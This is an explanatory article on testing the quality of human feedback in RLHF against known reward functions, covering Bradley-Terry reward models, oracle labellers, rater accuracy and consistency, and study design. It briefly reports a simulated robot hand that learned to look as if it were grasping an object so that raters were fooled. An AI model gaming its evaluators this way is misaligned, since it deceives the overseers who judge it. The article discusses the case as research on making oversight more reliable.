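# Estimating the quality of human feedback by comparing learned reward models with known reward functions

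## What it means to test human feedback against a known reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People judge samples of this behaviour, most often by picking the better of two. A second program learns to predict those judgements, and the system then trains on the predictions. Casper, Davies and colleagues called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the most capable language models in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

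The method is only as good as the human judgements it learns from, and in ordinary use there is rarely an independent standard for checking them. A simulated task can provide one. The experimenter picks a task in which good behaviour has an exact definition, hides that definition from the learning system, trains the system on people's answers, and measures how closely the result matches the definition.

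### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. In an Atari game, the reward can be the points the game awards; for a simulated robot, it can be the distance covered minus a penalty for falling over. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The sum of rewards over all or part of an episode is called the return.

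Nobody knows how to write a reward function for most of the things people want done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, which would require a reward function that turns raw sensor readings into a score. The researchers instead learned the reward function from human comparisons. A rater watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and indicated which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. The researchers discarded answers of the last kind and stored the rest.

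The reward model is a neural network that takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and puts out a number, its estimate of the reward. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted returns of two segments, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

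Only the difference in return matters, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose each segment has three steps. The reward model currently predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 for segment A, a return of 2.0, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for segment B, a return of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater prefers A and 0.27 that the rater prefers B. Training measures the mismatch between this prediction and the rater's answer by the cross-entropy loss, which for a single clear answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. This pushes the predicted difference towards the segment the rater picked, with a strength equal to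 the probability the model gave the other segment. The push is 0.27 towards A if the rater picks A, and 0.73 towards B if the rater picks B.

We can't tell from one answer which of the three steps made A better. But Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, over thousands of comparisons, the kinds of steps that often appear in preferred segments get high predicted rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize predicted reward. In the 2017 system, reward learning and policy training ran at the same time, so raters kept seeing new behaviour from the improving policy.

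Comparisons do not determine a unique reward function. Adding 5 to the reward of every step in the example raises both returns by 15, so their difference stays at 1 and every prediction stays the same. A learned reward can therefore have very different values from the true one and still rank all behaviour identically, so comparing the two requires special distance measures rather than plain subtraction.

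### Why ordinary use gives no independent check

A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback has no known reward, such as a game score, to check its reward model against. Developers therefore judge the reward model indirectly, as Casper and colleagues describe, by training a policy on it and having people evaluate the policy's output. The result then depends on every choice made in training the policy, from the algorithm to the amount of computing used. A worse problem is that the evaluation and the training both rely on human approval, so errors in the training are likely to recur in the evaluation.

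Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. If such people supply the training comparisons, the reward model learns not to penalize those errors, and the policy isn't trained to avoid them. If similar people then evaluate the finished system's summaries, they miss the errors again and approve, so neither training nor evaluation reveals the problem.

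A common second check is to hold back some of the human answers and count how often the reward model predicts them. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports accuracies of about 59% to 65% for models trained on people's comparisons of summaries, where random guessing would give 50%. This check catches a model that has failed to learn what the raters think, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right. The accuracy is also hard to interpret because raters often disagree. In three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues list, one of which produced the comparisons of summaries, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of the reward model's misses must come from raters contradicting one another, but it is hard to say how many without an outside standard.

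### The idea of the test

Researchers can get an outside standard by using a task that already has a reward function. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if a person's preferences follow some reward function, an agent trained on those preferences should earn a high total reward under that function. Anyone who knows the function can then score the agent, and the target is the score of an agent trained directly on the function. Christiano and colleagues applied this test to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used it again.

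Knowing the reward also lets a program stand in for the rater. This program, called the oracle labeller, adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher return, or records a tie if the returns are equal. Its answers contain no mistakes, so training a reward model on them shows how well the same training procedure works without rater error.

Researchers have mostly used this arrangement to test learning algorithms, with the oracle labeller giving the feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work on learning from preferences from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. To assess the feedback instead, the experimenter keeps the algorithm fixed and varies who gives the feedback. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues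 (2023) describe software that collects several kinds of feedback. They proposed adding a display that would estimate the quality of a user's feedback while the user works, by comparing a reward model trained on that feedback with a ground-truth model. The system was still under development, and they had not yet run it in a large user study.

A test of this kind can be small. In a user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), researchers showed participants three recorded runs chosen under the true reward, asked them ten preference questions for each of two tasks, and scored the reward learned from their answers. The study had the same parts as a test of human feedback, but the researchers were evaluating the questions more than the participants, because they wanted to know which ways of choosing and explaining questions worked best.

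### Accuracy, consistency and informativeness

"Quality" is a loose word for what such a test measures. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it broadly as the value of the information for the reward model, and lists correctness and timing as the main considerations. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) derives seven quality metrics from a survey of 141 papers. A test against a known reward needs to distinguish three properties, because a rater can have one and lack the others.

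An answer is accurate if the rater picks the segment with the higher return under the true reward. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the rater's answers with the oracle labeller's answers to the same questions.

Consistency, meaning that raters give the same answer when a question is repeated, is a poor substitute for accuracy, although an experimenter can check it without knowing any reward. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using raters who saw only two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it seemed to be reaching for the object, and the raters could not tell the difference. A rater with that view can give the same wrong answer to the same clip every time, and other raters with the same view will agree, so checks that use only human answers will miss the mistake.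 The simulator holds the true distance between the hand and the object, so comparing the raters' answers with a reward function based on that distance would reveal the mistake.

Informativeness is how much an answer narrows down which reward function is the right one. Suppose two candidates for a walking robot are equally likely, one that rewards only speed and one that rewards speed but heavily penalizes falls. A rater who compares a robot running upright with a robot lying still will almost always be right to prefer the runner. The runner scores higher under both candidates, so the answer leaves them equally likely and provides no information. If the rater instead compares a fast lunge that ends in a fall with a slow, steady walk, the right answer depends on which candidate is correct. An answer from someone who gets such questions right only 80% of the time raises the probability of the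 candidate it supports from 50% to 80%, which is a gain of 0.28 bits. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would therefore rank a rater with a perfect record on easy questions above one who makes some mistakes on hard questions, even though the second rater's answers provide more information about the reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that a rater who makes mistakes can sometimes reveal more about the true reward than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better segment 52% of the time when the returns differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Over many answers, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is. An infallible rater always picks the better segment, so their answers give only an order of preference, which may not be enough to recover the true reward. Mistakes are informative in this way only if they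 become rarer as the difference grows.

Even a good answer about which of two segments is better provides at most one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences provide only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

### What a gap does not explain

A learned reward can differ from the true one even when the raters make no mistakes. Rater error is still an obvious possible cause, because people have limited time and attention, and those paid per example have a reason to hurry.

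The reward model can be at fault. Many different functions fit the same set of answers, and Casper and colleagues list cases in which reward models trained on correct labels relied on incidental features of the environment. The choice of data matters too. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong with the oracle labeller answering, but took all the questions from the start of training. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The answers were all correct, but the questions never covered the behaviour the agent later learned.

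The known reward is a rule that somebody wrote, and it may not be the rule that the raters were applying. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) found that people's labels differed from simulated ones 30% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to randomness on both sides, but more to the hand-written reward, which rejected behaviour that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted it. Counting all of that 30% as human error would overstate the raters' mistakes. A mismatch can also make raters look better. In the 2017 experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, human answers produced better results than the oracle labeller's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

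A single comparison between learned and true reward cannot separate these causes, so the test proceeds in steps, each of which removes one explanation or more:

1. The experimenter chooses the task and its reward, and makes sure that the raters know what to judge and can see it.
2. The raters answer, and the experimenter checks their answers directly against the oracle labeller's, before any training.
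3. The experimenter trains one reward model on the human answers and others, the control models, in the same way on the oracle labeller's answers, with and without added errors.
4. The experimenter compares each learned reward with the true reward.
5. A policy trains on each learned reward, and the experimenter scores its behaviour by the true one.
6. Where the human-trained model falls short of the controls, the experimenter looks for the cause in the pattern of the raters' disagreements with the known reward.

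## Setting up the test: the task, the known reward and the raters

The test needs a task whose reward the experimenter knows and the raters can judge by eye. Matters of taste are unsuitable because they may have no true reward, as Metz and colleagues point out in their survey of feedback. Tasks are also unsuitable if the reward depends on something the raters can't see, such as depth in the flat images of the robot hand.

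### Where the known reward comes from

The known reward is usually the score built into a simulator. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had 20 people teach simulated robots by judging clips of one to two seconds. The seven who worked with Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, had to make it move to the right as fast as possible. Cheetah's built-in reward is for the same goal, so the researchers could use it to score what the robot learned. The six who worked with Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to teach it a backflip. Hopper's built-in reward is for hopping forward, so the researchers had to judge the backflips by watching them.

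Using a built-in score assumes that raters pursue the goal it measures. Written instructions help, but they can differ from the score. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked ten people with experience of reinforcement learning to compare clips of Hopper. Their instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which the centre was higher. Hopper's standard reward has no term for height. It combines forward speed with a bonus for each step the robot stays upright and a small penalty for effort, so a rater who follows the instructions perfectly will sometimes disagree with it. An experimenter can measure this disagreement in advance by writing the instructions as a program, running it on the same pairs and counting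 how often its answers differ from the oracle labeller's.

The alternative is a calibration reward, a reward function that the experimenter chooses and asks people to apply. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues picked four reward functions at random and asked for feedback five times under each. They used the 20 answers to fit the rationality coefficient (beta), which measures how strongly answers depend on differences in reward. People may need teaching before they can apply an unfamiliar reward. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), researchers expressed the rewards of a delivery task in dollars and removed the answers of people who did badly on questions about the rules.

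With a calibration reward, the experimenter doesn't have to guess what the rater wants. The method assumes that raters understand the rule, remember it and will apply it even when their own judgment differs. The results measure how well people apply a rule they have just learned. These results apply to people's own preferences only if people make similar mistakes when they judge by their own standards.

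Whichever source the experimenter uses, the instructions have to specify what raters should judge. If a clip ends with a robot moving fast but about to fall, the oracle labeller adds up only the reward inside the clip, while a rater may reasonably mark it down for the coming fall. Even small changes of wording can matter. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the question put to raters brought their choices closer to the formula the researchers were aiming for, although the effect was significant only for some formulas in some settings.

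Checking that raters understand the task is worth the few minutes it takes. White and colleagues showed their participants sample videos of good and bad behaviour and offered them practice runs. Even so, a Cheetah trained on one participant's ratings finished with a reward below −10, while the other runs all finished above zero and usually above 20. The researchers suspected that some participants had not understood the task, but they had no test results to confirm it.

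Paying raters for accuracy is a less reliable way to get them to apply the rule. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) cites several studies of labelling work in which performance bonuses did not improve the labels, and others in which higher wages produced more labels but not better ones. Paying by the session instead of by the answer at least means that raters don't earn more by hurrying.

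### Which behaviour to show

The experimenter has to decide which parts of the recorded behaviour to show the raters. The simplest method is to draw segments at random. Another is to show increasingly skilled behaviour, which imitates the progress of training. A third is to choose the questions whose answers should improve the reward model most. A common way to do this is to train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the pair of segments on which their predictions differ most.

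The choice of pairs has a large effect on how accurate the raters appear. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better segment 98% of the time when the returns differ by 4, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. If four fifths of the pairs are the easier kind and the rest are the harder kind, this rater's accuracy is 91%, but with the proportions reversed, the same rater's accuracy is 69%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the differences in return, and two raters' accuracies are comparable only if their questions were equally hard.

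In an experiment by Kompatscher and colleagues, each participant used one interface to compare single clips and another to compare groups of clips. Measured against the true reward, 12.8% of the preferences from the first interface were wrong, and 10.8% of those from the second. But the participants had picked about a third of the group comparisons themselves, and the researchers' simulations suggest that errors are rarer between two uniform groups than between two single clips, because misjudgements of individual clips partly cancel out. The lower error rate is a good reason to use the group interface, but it doesn't show that people judged any given pair of clips more accurately with it.

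Showing increasingly skilled behaviour creates a different problem. If accuracy drops near the end of a session, the rater may be tired, or the later clips may be harder to tell apart. Questions chosen because the reward models are uncertain about them are useful for training, but they are unrepresentative by design and so make a poor sample for measuring accuracy. An experimenter can avoid both problems by sorting the possible pairs of clips into bands by their difference in true return, drawing equally from each band and shuffling the order.

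### The same questions for everyone, or new ones

Kompatscher and colleagues collected feedback during training, as Christiano and colleagues had in 2017. Their participants gave feedback in seven rounds of three minutes, and after each round the system retrained its models for about two minutes and generated new videos. So from the second round on, each participant watched behaviour that depended on their own earlier answers. A careful rater may soon have to choose between two competent hops while a careless one is still comparing falls, so the careful rater could end up with lower accuracy.

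When participants all rate recordings from the same fixed set, researchers can attribute differences in the ratings to the participants. The user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* took this approach. Eight participants rated segments from a fixed dataset in one or both of two tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. They could choose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They also often gave different ratings to recordings with similar returns. Metz and colleagues designed RLHF-Blender to work either with recordings collected in advance or with an agent that trains during the session. They prefer the recordings because training during the session may need careful synchronization and tuning.

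But a fixed set can't include behaviour that a policy learns later. The Pong agent had this problem because its questions all came from the start of training. Including recordings from every stage of training reduces the risk. A study that needs online training can still make its raters comparable by giving them all the same short block of fixed questions.

### What to record

Some questions should appear twice to measure how often raters change their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the same person may answer the same question differently depending on context. The left and right clips should be swapped the second time. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

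Raters also need a way to say that they cannot tell. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that this option can reduce errors in the labels, but it also lets a rater skip the hard questions. A rater who gets all of 60 easy questions right and 60% of 40 hard ones has an accuracy of 84%. If the same rater answers "cannot tell" to 30 of the hard questions and the experimenter drops those, the accuracy rises to 94%. The record should therefore include these answers and the pairs they belong to, and keep them separate from "equally good", which is a claim about the reward that the oracle labeller can check.

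Response times help to identify careless answers. Participants in the study by White and colleagues gave about 8.7 preferences a minute, or one every seven seconds. An answer given before the clips finish playing is probably a guess. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because they can reflect a hard question as much as a struggling rater. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating of a single clip, mainly because many of the pairs were very similar.

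The record of each answer must also include the rater's identity, the answer's position in the session and the stage of training the clips came from. Without identities, one rater who misread the instructions can't be distinguished from a small error rate spread over everyone. The order is needed to detect the effects of fatigue and practice.

### RLHF-Blender as a design for such studies

RLHF-Blender brings most of these choices together in one program. It shows recorded behaviour, collects feedback, stores it in a standard format with the time and the user's identity, and trains reward models on it. Users can give five types of feedback by scoring a recording, ranking two or more recordings, correcting an action, demonstrating the task or marking the features that matter, for example by brushing over part of an image. The experimenter can switch each type on or off, so the same people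 can judge the same recordings in different ways.

Metz and colleagues list six influences on the quality of feedback that they want such studies to measure. Three can be studied directly: the type of feedback, the task, and how far the agent being shown has progressed in training. The other three are the rater's personality, the rater's knowledge and the mental demand of answering. The researchers expect to measure these only in part, because they are hard to separate from other influences. For example, a rater may find the questions exhausting because they know little about the task, or because the task is exhausting for everyone.

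They suggest treating beta as a weighted sum of contributions from the influences, and estimating each contribution by holding that influence fixed and averaging over the others. They concede that this is generally infeasible. Even three settings for each of the six influences give 729 combinations, so a real study has to vary one or two influences and keep the rest constant.

Metz and colleagues' proposal for continuous calibration is more practical. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated their raters once, at the start. Metz and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because many influences are at work and some change during a session. They propose mixing questions with a known reward into the session, or switching to a block of them at set times. The experimenter can repeat earlier questions in the same way to measure consistency. If a rater's accuracy on the known questions drops after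 half an hour, the experimenter has grounds to trust that rater's other late answers less.

The test works best when the true reward is known for some of the behaviour in the task, because questions about that behaviour then look like all the others. If the questions with known answers follow a different rule, raters will notice the switch and may take more care over them, so their accuracy on those questions would overstate the quality of their other answers.

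The 2023 paper on RLHF-Blender reported no large user study. Its 2025 follow-up, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, used program-generated feedback and left human feedback as the next step. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes another annotation platform, with large datasets of crowdsourced feedback. The studies that scored people's feedback by a known reward are much smaller. White and colleagues had 14 participants, on Cheetah and Swimmer, Kompatscher and colleagues had ten, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* had eight. None of these studies set out to separate the six influences.

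### A worked design for a small study

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how accurately people compare clips of running robots, whether they stay accurate throughout a session, and whether a reward model can learn from their answers. The standard reward for the task, Cheetah, includes a small penalty for effort. Viewers can't see effort, so the experimenter removes the penalty and rewards only the distance moved forward. The experimenter can then explain the whole reward to raters by telling them that the better clip is the one in which the robot gets further to the right, however clumsy it looks.

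The recordings come from ten versions of one policy, saved at regular intervals from the start of training to the end. Each version supplies 100 two-second segments. The experimenter holds out 20 segments from each version, which no rater sees and no reward model trains on, to compare the learned rewards with the true one later. These 200 segments are plenty because they form 19,900 pairs, which the oracle labeller can label without human effort. They should come from separate episodes, since neighbouring segments of the same run look almost identical.

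Twenty raters take part. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 80%, the study will estimate that average to within about 4 points. With five raters the margin would be 11 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 80 raters.

Each rater answers 210 questions:

- 90 common pairs, the same for everyone, make the raters comparable. They come in equal numbers from three bands, in which the difference in distance is under 10%, 10% to 30%, or over 30% of what the fully trained robot covers in two seconds. If the distances were spread evenly from zero to that maximum, random pairing would put only 19% of pairs in the hardest band and 49% in the easiest.
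- 90 pairs that no other rater sees, drawn from the same bands, provide variety for training. Together with the common pairs they make 1,890 different pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues put the number of comparisons needed for a simple behaviour such as walking forward at over 700, so this leaves some room for error.
- 30 repeats of common pairs, ten from each band and with the sides swapped, measure consistency. For a single rater the result is rough, within about 13 points if the rater is 85% consistent, but all the raters together supply 200 repeats in each band.

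At the pace White and colleagues observed, 210 questions take about 24 minutes. The experimenter splits them into three blocks of 70, with breaks. Every block contains 30 common pairs, ten from each band, and each rater gets the common pairs in a different random order. Differences in accuracy between the blocks then reflect time instead of the choice of questions. The experimenter puts repeated pairs in the second and third blocks, at least 35 questions after they first appeared, so that raters are unlikely to remember their answers.

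Raters can answer "left", "right" or "cannot tell". There is no "equally good" option because exact ties almost never occur when the reward is a distance. Raters who choose "cannot tell" must then guess, so the experimenter can calculate accuracy with and without those questions.

Before the session, raters answer ten written two-choice questions about the rule, such as whether a robot that falls after three metres beats one that walks two metres. They must get at least nine right, which someone guessing would do about 1% of the time. The questions are in writing because a test with clips would also screen out people who understand the rule but misjudge distances, and their errors are part of what the study should measure.

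Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should also train a reward model on the oracle labeller's answers to all 1,890 pairs. If that model ranks the held-out segments badly, the problem is in the questions or the training, and it is too early to collect human answers to the same questions.

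## Checking the raters' answers against the known reward

The first check on the raters is their agreement rate, the share of questions on which a rater gives the same answer as the oracle labeller program. It can be calculated without training a reward model. The rate depends heavily on how the experimenter treats undecided answers and on how hard the pairs were, so a single percentage isn't enough.

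### Ties and "cannot tell" answers

In *AlignDiff* (2023), a paper about making simulated robots move in requested styles, crowd workers compared clips of a two-legged robot and judged in which clip it moved faster and in which it held its torso higher. Their answers matched the simulator's own values on 85.6% of pairs for speed and 84.3% for torso height. When the researchers excluded pairs that workers had called equivalent, the rates rose to 97.0% and 98.2%, so the workers' measured error rate depends heavily on how ties are treated.

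If the simulator's values never tie exactly, the lower figure counts every "equivalent" as a mistake, although a worker who sees no difference hasn't picked the wrong clip. The higher figure favours raters who avoid hard pairs. A compromise is to give half a point for each undecided answer, because a guess would be right half the time. For speed this gives about 91%, assuming workers called about 12% of the pairs equivalent. The experimenter should still report the accuracy on decided pairs and the share of undecided ones, since neither can be read from the combined score. In the study design above, raters who choose "cannot tell" must then guess, so the experimenter scores those guesses instead of giving half points. If the guesses are right 65% of the time, the raters can see some of the differences they thought they couldn't.

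When the reward is a distance or a speed, two returns are almost never exactly equal, so an oracle labeller that records only exact ties will mark almost every "equally good" answer wrong. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes a program that imitates an imperfect rater by answering "equal" whenever the two returns differ by less than a threshold. Another of its simulated raters skips a pair if both returns are very low, because neither clip then shows the desired behaviour. An experimenter can give the oracle labeller a similar threshold and count "equally good" as correct when the difference is below it. The experimenter has to fix the threshold before anyone looks at the answers, because otherwise they could choose one that makes the raters look more accurate.

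Raters differ widely in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports tie rates from 0% to 25.7% among people comparing the aesthetic quality of items, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Published figures don't always make clear how ties were treated. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of language-model responses. They gave the same label 70% of the time and opposite labels 4.5% of the time. With ties left out, the figures were 77% and 6.5%. The last two figures add up to only 83.5%, so the remaining pairs must include some that one of the groups had called equal.

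### Results by difficulty

The experimenter should report accuracy separately for each band of difference in return. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even the researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. They had to infer difficulty from how the summaries were produced, whereas an experimenter with a known reward can measure the difference in return directly.

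In the small study described above, each rater answers 60 different pairs in each band. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, 60 answers give an estimate of accuracy to within about 10 points. That is precise enough to notice a rater who gets 95% of easy pairs right and 60% of hard ones, but not to rank two raters whose accuracy differs by five points.

A rater's accuracy should rise as the differences in known reward grow. If it stays flat, the rater is making mistakes that have little to do with the reward, such as pressing the wrong key. If it falls, the rater is probably judging by something other than the known reward.

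A figure that looks like an accuracy can instead measure agreement with the researchers' own judgments. *Uni-RLHF* compared crowd workers' labels for 300 segments from a driving task with the researchers' annotations, which it called "oracle" annotations. Workers who had seen five annotated examples agreed with the researchers more than workers who had only read the task description. Agreement reached 98% when the researchers also discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on questions the researchers had answered themselves. This shows that instructions and filtering can get workers to judge as the researchers do, which the filter partly guarantees, but not that the researchers judged the driving correctly.

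### Repeated questions

If a rater makes random mistakes on a fraction e of the pairs, the two answers to a repeated question match when both are right or both are wrong, so

consistency = (1 − e)² + e²

An error rate of 20% gives a consistency of 68%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) happens to report the same consistency for people comparing chatbot responses. Ten participants returned after three days, judged 75 pairs again, and preferred the same response in 51. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". There was no known reward, so nobody can tell which of two conflicting answers was wrong.

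When the reward is known, consistency helps to explain accuracy. A rater who is 80% accurate and 68% consistent behaves as if all their mistakes were random. A rater who is 80% accurate and 95% consistent must be repeating most of their mistakes, because that consistency allows a random error rate of only about 3%. The calculation assumes that every pair has the same error rate, so the experimenter should do it separately within each band. It also assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers.

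How consistent raters appear also depends on what counts as the same answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes repeat ratings collected after a long delay, with the order of the two responses reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, which is a more lenient standard than an exact match. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators. An experimenter using robot clips could do the same by showing one clip on both sides, where the only right answer is that they are equal or that the rater can't tell.

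Researchers can look for inconsistency even in data without planned repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores the same annotator gave to nearly identical items and treats a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. It finds such gaps throughout two widely used datasets. People can also contradict themselves when the feedback format changes, as in a study cited by Kaufmann and colleagues where preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings.

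### Agreement between raters

Two raters who guess between left and right will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement among a group of raters that corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each answer's overall share and adding the results. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

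Suppose 16 of 20 raters choose "left" on a question and four choose "right". The 20 raters form 190 pairs, of which 120 agree on "left" and 6 on "right", so 66% of pairs agree. If every question splits 16 to 4, and "left" and "right" are equally common overall, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.33. Raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would produce about the same kappa, so a value this low doesn't mean the raters are useless.

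The usual form of Fleiss' kappa requires every question to have the same number of answers, and the common pairs in the small study meet this requirement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, because its annotators rated different sets of items on an ordered scale.

Kappa measures how much raters agree, even when they agree on the wrong answer. Suppose 20 raters compare 100 pairs of running robots. On 70 pairs, 19 of the 20 are right. On the other 30, the robot that moves its legs faster covers less ground, and 18 of the 20 wrongly choose it. The group's accuracy is 69.5% and its kappa is about 0.75. A second group with the same accuracy, but whose mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, would have a kappa of about 0.15. The first group's answers are worse for training despite the higher kappa. A majority vote in the first group would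 be wrong on all 30 misleading pairs, while a majority vote in the second would be wrong on only about 4 of the 100 pairs.

Real raters seem to fall between these extremes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeller had independently had a 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every comparison, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. So the labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, either because these were harder or because the labellers shared a view that the researchers didn't.

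Recruitment can also raise agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a project in which labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but some of that agreement may reflect a screening that selected people who agreed with the researchers. People agree less about vaguer qualities. When three of the *AlignDiff* workers judged the same 100 pairs, all three gave the same answer on speed 84% of the time, but on which robot moved more like a human only 72% of the time. The simulator has no true value for human-likeness, so nobody can check whether the majority was right.

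### Fitting the rationality coefficient

The accuracy figures for the bands can be condensed into one number, the rationality coefficient (beta). With beta included, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater picks the better of two segments as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD))

where D is the difference in true return. A rater with a beta of zero guesses. As beta grows, mistakes become rarer and are increasingly confined to small differences.

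The usual way to estimate beta is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the rater's answers most probable. Suppose a rater, Anna, answers 100 pairs that differ by 1 unit of return and gets 73 right, then answers 100 pairs that differ by 2 units and gets 88 right. A beta of 1 predicts 73.1 and 88.1 correct answers, which almost exactly matches her results. The best estimate is 0.996, plus or minus about 0.25.

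Another rater, Ben, also gets 161 of the 200 pairs right, but he errs equally often on easy and hard pairs.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 100 pairs that differ by 1 | 73 | 80 |
| Correct out of 100 pairs that differ by 2 | 88 | 81 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Fitted beta | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Correct answers that the fitted beta predicts | 73 and 88 | 71 and 86 |

The fitted betas are too close to distinguish Anna from Ben, but the model fits only Anna's answers. Ben does better than it predicts on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. With 100 pairs in each band, a mismatch this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Easier pairs would show the difference more clearly. On 50 pairs that differ by 4 units, Anna should make about one mistake and Ben about ten.

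Lee and colleagues' simulated raters include one that follows the Bradley-Terry model with a beta of 1 and another that always knows the right answer but gives the wrong one in 10% of cases. Their program can also combine the two by choosing an answer with the Bradley-Terry model and then reversing it with a fixed probability ε. An experimenter can fit both beta and ε to a person's answers if the questions include some very easy pairs. If the person's accuracy on the easy pairs levels off at 90% instead of approaching 100%, ε is about 10%.

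Several practical points affect the estimate:

- Beta depends on the units of the reward. A rater with a beta of 1 per metre has a beta of 0.01 per centimetre, so betas are comparable between tasks only after the experimenter has put the rewards on a common scale.
- A rater who makes no mistakes has no finite estimate, because a higher beta always fits a perfect record better. With 20 questions that all differ by 3 units, someone whose true beta is 1 would have a perfect record 38% of the time. Harder questions make this less likely.
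- A single beta for everyone averages over real differences. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback have to vary with the person, the context and time, since people learn and lose energy during a session.

Using a separate beta for each rater and each block of questions partly meets Lindner and El-Assady's objection. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further by proposing that beta vary with the expected reliability of each answer. Lindner and El-Assady also criticize the simulated raters of Lee and colleagues because they are not based on human data. People's answers under a known reward could show which of these simulated raters are realistic.

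### Ghosal and colleagues' test of fitted betas

A learning system has to assume a value for beta when it interprets people's answers. Many systems in effect assume 1 by leaving beta out of the formula. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it helps to measure beta instead.

The task used a 10 by 10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigned a number to each colour. The learner kept a list of 1,000 candidate reward functions and updated the probability of each after every answer. It received three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, in which the person steered through the grid; comparisons of two routes; and emergency stops, in which the person chose where a route should end.

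The researchers fitted beta to the 20 calibration answers by maximum likelihood. They then asked for five answers under a new reward, which the learner inferred using the fitted beta. Finally, they trained a policy on the inferred reward and measured its regret under the true one, scaled so that 0 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour.

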